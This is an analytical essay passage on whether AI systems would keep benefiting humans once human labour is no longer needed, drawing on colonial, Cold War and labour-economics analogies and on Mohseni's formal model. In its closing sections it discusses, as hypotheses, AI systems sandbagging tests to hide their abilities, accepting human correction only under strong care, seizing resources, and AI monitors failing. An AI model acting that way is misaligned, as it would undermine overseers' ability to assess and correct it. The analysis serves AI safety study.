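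The British resumed the gifts after the French had lost, which complicates the idea that the gifts depended on rivalry. The nations had shown that they could make the forts very expensive to hold. This corresponds to the case in Mohseni's model where humans receive benefits because of the damage they could do, not because of their help. The chiefs had also set aside old rivalries and coordinated their plans in secret, so the British could not easily deal with one nation at a time.

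The Native nations found it harder to keep their land. The British crown drew a boundary along the Appalachian Mountains and ordered colonists to stay east of it, but didn't have enough troops to stop them from crossing. When the colonists rebelled in 1775, most of the nations sided with Britain and defended forts they had recently tried to destroy. Britain lost, and in the treaty of 1783 it ceded the land south of the Great Lakes to the United States without consulting its Native allies.

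The treaties of 1763 and 1783 support the claim that European powers left their native allies out of the settlements, but the rivals did not have to conspire against those allies to do so. They fought until one lost, and the loser's concessions included land where its allies lived.

Before 1763, Native nations met most of the conditions for gaining from the rivalry between Britain and France. Both empires wanted their furs, warriors and fort sites, the nations could offer these to either side, and taking them by force was expensive. France's defeat removed one of the two competitors. Growing numbers of settlers then weakened the nations' position further, because settlers wanted land and could often take it without Native help.

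### When the buyers merged

In the far north, competition for furs ended without a war. Merchants and traders based in Montreal formed the Northwest Company, which competed with the Hudson's Bay Company until the two merged in 1821. The merged company was the only buyer in its territory until the late 1840s, when trappers to the south became serious competitors.

eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* adds that the company paid its suppliers in credit. They had to spend it at the post where they sold their furs, so they couldn't shop around for better prices. The company began paying cash only in the late nineteenth century, when railways were bringing rival traders much closer.

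### Did the Cold War raise aid?

During the Cold War, the superpowers competed for the loyalty of poorer countries, partly by giving them aid. Devpolicy's *All (geo)politics is local* (2024) describes aid as a key part of this largely zero-sum contest. The economists Alberto Alesina and David Dollar found that countries that voted with a donor in the United Nations General Assembly generally received more aid.

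Boschini and Olofsgård (2005), in *Foreign Aid*, tested whether the rivalry raised total aid. They used data on 17 Western donors from 1970 to 1997. Their measure of the threat to those donors was military spending by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and from 1990 by Russia. They then estimated how aid changed with the threat, allowing for each donor's income, population, aid the year before and several other factors.

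A greater threat could have reduced aid, because donors would have needed more money for their own armies. If aid rose with the threat instead, that suggests donors were using much of it to buy security. The table uses Boschini and Olofsgård's estimates to show how much aid changed when the other side's military spending was 10% higher in the same year.

| Donors | 1970s and 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
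| All 17 | +6.2% | about 0% |
| Canada, Denmark, Netherlands, Norway and Sweden | +2.2% | +0.4% |
| The other 12 | +7.3% | about 0% |
| United States alone | +9.2% | +0.3% |

Aid budgets change slowly, so the full effect would have taken longer to appear. By the same estimates, a lasting 10% rise in Eastern military spending would eventually have increased aid from all 17 donors by about 14%. The effect in the first row of the table, for the 1970s and 1980s, could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. The five donors in the second row have a reputation for caring less about strategy, and the estimate for them is not clearly different from zero.

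These results are weaker than the number of countries suggests, because all the donors faced the same threat each year. The study therefore has only 28 separate measurements of that threat, and correcting for this leaves the main result only marginally significant. The size of the effect also depends on treating the 1990s as a separate period. When Boschini and Olofsgård assumed the same relationship throughout, 10% more military spending went with less than 1% more aid.

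It is also unclear which countries received the additional aid. The 2005 version of the study found that countries the United States had considered strategically important, judging by its military aid, received less development aid in the 1990s, although the results differed between donors. The published version, *Foreign aid* (Boschini and Olofsgård, 2007), found no robust effect of the end of the Cold War on how donors divided aid between countries.

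### Rulers gained more than their people

Rivalry can help a ruler by weakening the conditions attached to aid. Suppose a donor offers a ruler 10 a year if he holds fair elections, and he values the power he would lose by holding them at 5 a year. If nobody else offers him anything, he accepts and is 5 better off. But if a rival donor offers 9 with no conditions, the first donor must either pay more than 14 or drop its demand for elections. If it cares more about keeping an ally than about elections, it drops the demand. The ruler then gains 10 instead of 5, and voters lose the fair elections they would have had without the rival offer.

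Bearce and Tirone (2010), in *Foreign Aid Effectiveness and the Strategic Goals of Donor Governments*, similarly argue that aid helps economic growth by encouraging economic reform, but only when the donor has little to gain strategically. A donor that badly wants an ally cannot credibly threaten to stop paying if the ally refuses to reform. Consistent with this, they find that aid worked better after the Cold War than during it.

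Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, found the same pattern for democracy. An earlier study had found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997. Dunning reanalysed that study and found the effect only after the Cold War. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers authoritarian countries from 1973 to 2010, found that on average aid made democratic change less likely only during the Cold War, though rulers of strategically important countries could still use it to resist change afterwards.

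The end of the Cold War left African governments unable to play one donor off against another, as Mkandawire (2010) notes. They had already lost much of their power to bargain over donors' terms, because export prices had collapsed, debts had grown and private lenders had withdrawn. *Did aid promote democracy* (2015) argues that closer monitoring of aid also left rulers with less money to reward their supporters, which forced them to concede political rights to opponents. Some Africans may therefore have gained when their governments lost the ability to choose between donors. But communism was collapsing at the same time, and its effects on African politics are difficult to separate from those of aid.

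Rivalry could also help ordinary people if a superpower wanted an ally that could defend itself, and not just a cooperative government that would vote with it at the United Nations, because a strong ally needs healthy, productive people. Before the 1970s, the United States used aid to develop its allies' economies so that they could better resist Communism, according to Lee (2022), in *Foreign Aid, Development, and US Strategic Interests in the Cold War*. Lee points out that most research on Cold War aid misses this because it relies on data from the 1970s onwards. Stone (2010), in *Buying Influence*, studied aid from 1990 to 2001 and found that it raised growth most when donors had security motives and the recipient had capable institutions.

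Rulers and populations had different interests in the Great Lakes case too. Shortly before Pontiac's War, the British hanged an enslaved Native woman near Detroit for helping to kill her master, a British trader. The Ottawa saw the execution as a claim that they were now British subjects. The nations later won an exemption from British law, which protected their independence but probably did little for enslaved people like her.

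### The cost of being fought over

A rival that is losing the bidding may decide to fight instead. Suppose a country's loyalty is worth 30 to each of two superpowers, and the first already pays the country's government 20. The second could offer slightly more and gain almost 10, unless the first raised its payment. But if the second could spend 4 arming rebels who had an even chance of winning and would then be loyal for free, it would gain 11 on average. It would prefer the war even if the fighting did 200 worth of damage to the country, because the superpower would bear none of that damage.

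Both blocs supported guerrillas as well as governments. The Korean War killed perhaps two to three million people, the American war in Vietnam at least one million and possibly more than three million, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan around a million. These wars also had local causes, so the superpowers' rivalry is not to blame for every death, but their weapons and troops made the fighting far more destructive. Counting only the aid that governments received leaves out the people who lost most. Small states gained from the superpowers' competition for them only if it stayed peaceful, and their people usually had little say in whether it did.

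### How far the comparison with AI goes

Unlike the European powers in Africa, the rivals in these two cases did not begin by peacefully dividing up the weaker side. Britain could not easily conquer the Great Lakes nations in the 1760s, whereas European armies of the late nineteenth century could defeat most African states. The commenter's warning therefore applies best when the stronger side can easily take what it wants.

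Humans are building the AI systems themselves, which gives them an advantage that the Great Lakes nations and the Cold War states lacked. Another participant in the discussion raised this point in reply to a comparison between humans and horses, noting that horses did not build humans or bring them into a horse society. The commenter agreed that this is a huge advantage, but only if people use it to align AI systems or limit what those systems can do.

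To explain why, the commenter describes an imaginary island, Atlantis, in 1500. Its people have the technology of the ancient Greeks, but cliffs surround the island, so no army can land without their permission. They let European traders and workers in on their own terms, but their religion forbids them to understand European ideas. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. The commenter doubts that the Atlanteans would still be in control, even though they had agreed to every step.

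The religious ban represents people's inability to keep up with AI systems however hard they try. Real colonised peoples could in principle learn their rivals' methods, so their disadvantage didn't have to be permanent. The story assumes that the Atlanteans keep admitting newcomers while they could still stop, but a society that depended on newcomers for most of its work might find it very hard to stop.

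Donors' motives also differ from those the argument assumes for AI systems. Canada and the Scandinavian countries gave aid with little apparent regard for the Soviet threat, and aid to Africa recovered in the 2000s, when there was no rival superpower. Once AI systems stopped competing for humans, humans could not count on such generosity from systems that didn't care about them.

The biggest difference is that the weaker side in both cases still had labour and fighting strength the stronger powers could use. The Hudson's Bay Company needed hunters, and Britain needed allies because it had too few troops to control the forest. The commenter expects that humans would eventually become more of a liability than an asset to any AI system they sided with. In a war between AI systems, one that didn't have to avoid harming people could fight more freely.

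Sellers can lose a price premium when buyers find a substitute, as happened on a small scale in the fur trade. Hatters once paid extra for beaver pelts that Native people had worn for a year or more, because wear removed the coarse outer hairs and made the wool easier to turn into felt. From 1713 to 1726, a worn pelt sold for an average of 6.6 shillings and a fresh one for 5.5. Hatters then began treating fresh pelts with mercury salts to get the same effect, and from 1730 to 1770 fresh pelts were worth more in almost every year. Native hunters could still sell fresh pelts because the new process also needed beaver. But if AI systems replaced both human workers and human soldiers, most people might have nothing else to sell to the AI systems.

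## What happens when AI systems no longer need what humans supply?

Demand for what humans supply could end in three ways. AI systems could learn to produce it themselves, one rival could defeat the others or merge with them, or humans could permanently give away what the rivals were bidding for. The table shows how each would affect money, recognition and access rights.

| | Money | Recognition | Access rights |
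|---|---|---|---|
| **AI systems replace what humans supply** | AI systems own the chips and factories and buy from each other | AI systems enforce their own agreements | Robots build power plants where no human permit matters |
| **One rival wins, or the rivals merge** | The remaining system can charge a monopoly price | The remaining system has no rival to gain an advantage over | Each permit has only one bidder |
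| **Humans give it away permanently** | People sell their land and shares and spend the proceeds | A parliament grants legal standing that it can't withdraw | A town sells its site instead of renting it out |

In the example of the site by the dam, the town received about 90 because two systems bid against each other. If they merged, the site would still be worth 100 to the merged system, but with no rival bidder, the system might pay only 21. If they instead remained rivals but learned to build an equally good site elsewhere for 15, neither would pay more than 15 for the town's site. The town loses 20 by giving it up, so there would be no deal. The town would then be no worse off than before AI, as long as nobody took the site. If the town had sold the site outright in the first year, it would have collected about 90 but would have nothing to offer in the second.

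*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, suggests that rival AI systems could fuse their minds or jointly build a successor to avoid wasting resources on competition. Humans would then also lose what each rival had paid them to keep things from the other. France's defeat in 1763 similarly left the Great Lakes nations with only one empire to deal with.

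People can avoid a permanent sale by renting, and they might block a merger if they noticed it in time. Replacement is harder to prevent, because each step towards it makes something cheaper for somebody. A permanent sale can also speed up replacement, for example if an AI system builds its own power plants on the land it bought.

### Wages when computers can do the work

Economists have studied replacement mostly through its effect on wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy where computers can do any work that people can, given enough computing power. Suppose an AI system could do an hour of a nurse's work with $8 of computing. No employer would then pay the nurse more than $8 an hour, but one might well pay close to that, because hiring the nurse frees the computing for something else. In the long run, wages approach the cost of the computing that does the same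 work, so they don't fall to zero unless computing becomes free.

Some jobs might never go to computers. Restrepo distinguishes work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy, from work that doesn't, such as hospitality or live performance. Computers eventually do every kind of work that growth depends on, often alongside people. People may keep some of the other work to themselves, but only where their wages are too low to justify using computing instead.

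The way labour contributes to output also changes. Suppose output is initially the square root of the product of computing and labour. If half of the workers left, output would fall by 29%. Once computers can do everything, output is the sum of computing and labour, with labour measured by the computing it saves. If labour makes up 1% of that sum, losing half of the workers reduces output by only 0.5%. Restrepo concludes that in such an economy "we would not be missed".

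Labour's share of income approaches zero as computing grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹. That made the computers equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of eight billion people. If the higher estimate for the brain is right, computing would have to grow almost a billionfold before labour's share fell below 1%. The share would fall that far much sooner if AI systems could do the same work with less computing than a brain.

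Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages never fall below their pre-AI level. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they had produced before. This argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone would have to compete with AI for it. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both, however.

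Restrepo's more optimistic claim, that society as a whole gets richer, depends on people owning the computers and the land. If AI systems with their own goals owned the computers, they would receive almost all of the income.

### Why wages could rise first

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that replacement might appear to benefit workers until quite late. In its model, production requires many small tasks, and doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. People can do all of the tasks, while machines can do only the simpler ones.

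In one of their examples, machines able to do every task could do ten times as much work as people. The table gives results calculated from their formulas, with wages and output set to 1 before automation.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage | Output | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 | 84% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 11.0 | 14% |
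| 91% or more | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9% |

At first, automation lets people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, which limit how much the economy can produce, so wages rise to 6.8 times their starting level. But eventually there are too many people for the tasks that are left, and wages fall by about 85%, roughly back to where they began, while machines take over another 9% of tasks. This is consistent with Restrepo's result, but anyone who had taken out a mortgage based on peak wages would be unable to repay it. High wages are therefore weak evidence that demand for human work will last.

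The example holds the number of machines fixed. If people build machines quickly enough, labour stays scarce for longer and wages fall later. Korinek and Suh also find that wages can rise forever if people can always do enough tasks that machines can't. A society could create such tasks by reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. But if machines become able to do everything and society lets them, wages collapse no matter how much people save.

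*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) notes that seeing, moving and handling objects come easily to people but can require enormous amounts of computing. If automating essential physical work takes more computing than the economy can spare, people may keep doing that work for decades, and labour would keep a positive share of income.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues against Restrepo that the economy will still need people, because somebody has to decide what AI should do, check the results and accept liability for them. This is a good reason for human customers to employ other humans. But an AI system that wanted to prove theorems for its own purposes could check the proofs itself, and wouldn't need a person to confirm that the theorems were what people wanted. Deciding, checking and accepting liability therefore protect human income only as long as humans, or AI systems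 that care about humans, control enough of the spending.

### What happened to the horses

American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors and trucks had taken over most of their work. Horses could still pull ploughs, but on most farms the ploughing was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) reports that the fate of horses was one of the most common objections to his claim that AI would not make human labour worthless. Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something, but it didn't save most of them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Similarly, people might keep jobs as athletes or companions, but there might not be enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one.

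The comparison with horses exaggerates the danger in some ways. Unlike horses, people can own property, vote, save money and decide for themselves how many children to have. A person whose wage fell below the cost of food could live on savings or public support, but their safety would then depend on that support or those savings rather than on their wage.

Biology offers similar cases. Most complex cells depend on mitochondria, structures that were once independent bacteria. Mohseni cites a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to perform their essential function. Other unequal partnerships last because the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction, as people do with farm animals. Humans might also survive on such terms, but few people who hope to trade with AI systems envision that arrangement.

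### When governments stop needing taxpayers

People also get schools, hospitals and roads from governments, which rely on people's work. According to Mohseni, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought. If AI replaced both, institutions run by people could stop serving people even if no AI system set out to harm anyone.

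Suppose a school costs a government 10 to run, and its former pupils later pay 15 more in tax because of it. The government gains by running the school even if it doesn't care about children. If wages fell so far that the extra tax was only 1, the school would depend on the government's goodwill or on voters. Firms face the same choice when they decide whether to train new staff.

*Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this to states that live on revenue from oil or minerals and neglect their citizens. Governments that need little tax from their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. But Norway has a lot of oil and treats its citizens well. It was already a functioning democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the incentives that helped create them.

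But Norwegians still do most of Norway's work, including policing and defence. If AI systems did that work too, officials could ignore an election without risking a strike or a mutiny. People could still vote, but AI systems would have less reason to compete for their votes.

### How far has replacement gone?

By late 2026, AI had replaced some workers, but human labour was still generally needed. Garicano (2025) had called the evidence mixed a year earlier in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, although payroll data showed early-career employment falling in jobs more exposed to AI.

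AI developers also say that their systems do a growing part of AI research, but outsiders can rarely check these claims. Research is only one of the things AI systems need. People still build and repair chip factories, mine copper, install transformers and construct data centres. An AI system that could do all of its own research but none of this work would still depend on people.

An AI system would depend more on humans the further ahead it planned. A data centre might run for days without human help if nothing broke, so a system planning for the next week could be nearly independent. Over ten years, chips fail and somebody has to make new ones. Mohseni expects dependence to end when AI can do all the work that people do and robots can maintain the whole supply chain for computing. Neither had happened by late 2026, and better software alone would not bring about the second.

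### Would comparative advantage keep people employed?

The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful, arguing in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything.

Suppose an AI system can use an hour of computing either to make ten translations or to prove theorems worth $50 to it, while a person can make one translation an hour. Each translation the AI system makes means giving up $5 worth of theorems, so it gains by hiring the person for less than $5 an hour. Similarly, a busy surgeon who types quickly still employs a typist to free up time for surgery.

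The wage depends on computing being scarce. If computing became so plentiful that another hour of it added theorems worth only 2, the AI system would pay at most 0.20 for a translation. Smith accepts this and says his claim depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as limits on computing itself and restrictions on how much energy and land data centres can use.

He also makes an exception, which Mohseni discusses, for the case where energy can be turned into computing. Starving people to make more AI could then be profitable. Suppose the energy and land that support a person for an hour could instead run computing worth 6 to the AI system, while the person's work is worth at most 5 an hour. The AI system can then outbid the person for the resources they need to live. Comparative advantage still makes the person worth hiring, but not at a wage that covers their food.

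Restrictions on data centres could prevent this by reserving some energy and land for people, but governments would have to enforce them against AI systems willing to pay a great deal to get around them. Under such restrictions, people would keep their wages only as long as they controlled the rights to that energy and land.

### Might AI systems leave humans alone?

According to Mohseni, the writer Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI system with no need for humans would have less reason to harm them. It wouldn't need to force people to work or take over governments that no longer affected it.

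Mohseni accepts that if an AI system could get everything it wanted without taking anything people had, they would no longer gain from dealing with it but would be no worse off than they were before AI. In the example of the dam, the town would keep its site and its clinic while the AI system built its computers somewhere else.

But a system can have no use for people and still want their land. If seizing the town's site costs 5 and the next-best site costs 15, the system saves 10 by seizing it. If it had plenty of equally good sites for 4, it would leave the town alone. Barnett's argument is therefore most convincing for AI systems with modest goals or easy access to unused resources. Even a system that wanted nothing people owned might interfere with them to stop them from building a rival AI system.

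People could also lose out even if nothing were stolen from them. If AI systems bid up the price of land, a family that owned a farm could sell it at a high price or refuse to sell, while neighbours who rented would face higher rent. How each person fared would depend on what they owned when the bidding began.

Some people also want to be able to correct an AI system, even if they are well fed. Mohseni's Proposition 11 applies to an AI system with full bargaining power and a goal that can be fully satisfied. Suppose people with complete control would correct the system half of the time, the system expects to achieve 80% of its goal if left alone, and control makes up a fifth of human wellbeing. The system would then accept control only if it gave human wellbeing at least two-thirds of the weight in its decisions. It would have to give human wellbeing more weight to accept more effective oversight.

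### Would the law protect people who have nothing to offer?

According to Mohseni, the economist Robin Hanson proposed in *Prefer law to values* (2009) that humans could live on income from what they own, as retired people do. Retirees no longer work, but younger workers don't usually seize their savings. He thinks it matters most that humans and AI systems accept the same law, whether or not they share the same values.

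*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* responds with the example of a city that legally belongs to mice. The city's laws require people to use most of its property for the mice's benefit and to follow decisions the mice make by running over a board with the options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement predicts that people would end up with nearly all of the power. They can expect the arrangement to fail without knowing when or how it would.

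Hanson's proposal might survive this objection if AI systems needed the law themselves. Suppose AI systems own 99% of everything and humans own 1%. Taking the human share would add about 1% to what the AI systems have, which wouldn't justify even a 2% chance of starting a war over property that destroyed everything. Humans might therefore be safer owning little than owning a lot, and safer still if they owned shares in the same companies as the AI systems, because their property would then be hard to separate from the AI systems' property.

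The supplement argues that AI systems probably wouldn't worry that robbing humans sets a precedent for robbing one another. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't alarm the neighbours about their own property. AI systems might also be able to inspect each other's minds and confirm that a system willing to rob humans would never rob another AI system. If so, they could have a reliable law among themselves that didn't protect humans.

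Retired people also have protections that humans might lack. They can vote, many have children among the workers, and most workers expect to retire one day, whereas an AI system has no reason to expect to become human. But people, unlike mice, can read a contract and hire a lawyer. The city of mice therefore assumes an extremely large gap in ability, and it describes the far future of AI better than the next few years.

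Somebody also has to enforce the law. Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on AI systems keeping their promises because future trade is valuable, but that value disappears when humans have nothing left to sell. Mohseni points out that enforcement would then have to come from another AI system that cared about humans, or from some constraint built into the AI systems themselves. The law Hanson describes could still protect humans in either case, but they would first have to solve much of the alignment problem.

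### Threats and care

If an AI system gains nothing from human cooperation, Mohseni finds only two reasons it would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. Humans might be able to damage it, or it might care about them.

Threats protect humans less as the AI system's output grows, because the damage humans can do becomes a smaller share of that output. In the example where humans need a fifth of all resources to match their old standard of living, they would need the ability to destroy more than a fifth of the system's full output. They would also have to make the threat believable, which is difficult if carrying it out would ruin them too.

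Mohseni represents care by a number α from 0 to 1. An AI system gives a weight of α to the human payoff and 1 − α to its own output. If it leaves humans a share x_h, it gives up output of κx_h, where κ is its capability, and raises the human payoff from zero to the pre-AI baseline, b_H. For a fully independent system to prefer this to keeping everything, the gain has to outweigh the loss:

α × b_H ≥ (1 − α) × κx_h

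Rearranged, this is the bound in Mohseni's Proposition 3:

α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

With x_h = 0.2 and b_H = 0.63, a system with capability 10 gives up output worth 2 to provide humans with a payoff of 0.63, so α has to be at least 0.76. At a capability of 1,000, it gives up 200 for the same 0.63, and the minimum α rises to 0.997. These minimums apply however the parties bargain. A system with full bargaining power would set the human share itself, and its α would have to be slightly higher for it to choose a share as large as 0.2.

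The exact values depend on the units used for the two payoffs, so nobody could test a real AI system for an α of 0.997. The increase towards 1 also depends on the system having goals that are never satisfied. If a system wanted only a few theorems, the last fifth of the world's resources would be worth little to it, and modest care would be enough. Mohseni computed the median α required for AI systems with high independence and bargaining power, facing humans who would lose heavily from conflict. It was 0.984 when the value of output grew with capability and 0.511 when it did not.

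Growth might also let humans live as well as before on a smaller share of resources. This would help them a great deal if the AI system cared about them somewhat, but not if it didn't care at all. In Mohseni's model, if the productivity of resources used by humans grew as fast as the AI system's capability, the required α would stop rising. If that productivity always equaled the system's capability, an AI system with full bargaining power would need an α of only about 0.73, however capable it became.

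Mohseni doubts that human needs can shrink forever, because people will always need some land, food and energy. But the premise that AI systems would have endless uses for more resources is also uncertain. Many human goals are easy to satisfy, and developers might be able to train AI systems with similarly limited goals. Even then, a few systems with unlimited goals could take most of the available resources.

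### Competition can work against care

Rivalry can lead AI systems to offer humans better deals while they need what humans supply. Once they no longer need it, rivalry can put generous systems at a disadvantage. Suppose caring AI systems leave a fifth of the resources they control to humans, while others keep everything. If systems grow in proportion to what they keep, the selfish ones grow faster and eventually own nearly everything.

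People could prevent this by penalising the selfish systems. The average penalty has to be at least as large as the gift (Mohseni's Proposition 7). If monitors caught half of the selfish systems and took 30% of their resources, the average penalty would be 15%, which is less than the 20% that caring systems give up, so the selfish systems would still spread. If the monitors took 50% of those systems' resources instead, the average penalty would be 25% and the selfish systems would die out.

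The monitors might be AI systems too. As selfish systems spread among them, the monitors would catch fewer offenders, which would help the selfish systems spread further. Mohseni finds a tipping point beyond which the caring systems can't recover. So people can't rely on a single trustworthy AI system to look after them if it has to compete for resources with systems that give nothing away, because it falls behind faster the better it treats people.

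### Stopping while humans still can

People who foresee losing their bargaining position might stop developing AI before that happens. Suppose humans now get 60 units and an AI system gets 40. If development continues, there will be 1,000 units to divide, but the AI system will no longer need humans and will leave them only 10. Humans would do better to halt development and keep their 60.

Both sides lose a great deal as a result. If development continued and humans got 100, they would be better off and the AI system would have 900 instead of 40. The AI system would benefit from promising them 100 now, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why a declining state may start a war against a rising one.

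In Mohseni's Proposition 5, humans halt development whenever they expect a later deal to give them less than the present one. The AI system can avoid this only if it can commit to giving humans a share later, or cares enough about them to do so without being forced. A moderate amount of care can make matters worse. In one computed example, humans halted development, leaving both sides worse off, in 65% of the possible later situations when α, the measure of the system's care for humans, was 0, and in 86% when it was 0.8. The more caring system gave humans a better deal at the start, so they had more to lose by continuing. The figure fell to 43% at an α of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

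A binding promise would have to remain enforceable even against AI systems that might later outwit its enforcers. Humans could ask for payment in advance, such as ownership of power plants, but they would then have to defend the plants. Mohseni concludes that people should set up any such arrangement while they can still halt AI development, because if they wait, they would be negotiating from the weaker position the arrangement was meant to protect them from.

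The proposition also assumes that humanity can decide as one party to stop. A single country that stopped might lose its present gains without stopping anyone else, and companies that expected to own the AI systems would have reason to continue. The towns that undercut each other for an AI system's business faced the same coordination problem.

People would also have to recognise when to stop. If they halted only very capable AI systems, each capable system would gain by appearing less capable. Mohseni's Proposition 6 shows that even a system that cared about humans would hide its abilities if it lost little enough by hiding them and valued continuing to operate. A low test score would then be weak evidence of low ability. Mohseni therefore recommends also monitoring how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power. A chip factory that runs without workers would be much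 harder to hide than an ability, which a system can conceal by answering test questions wrongly on purpose.
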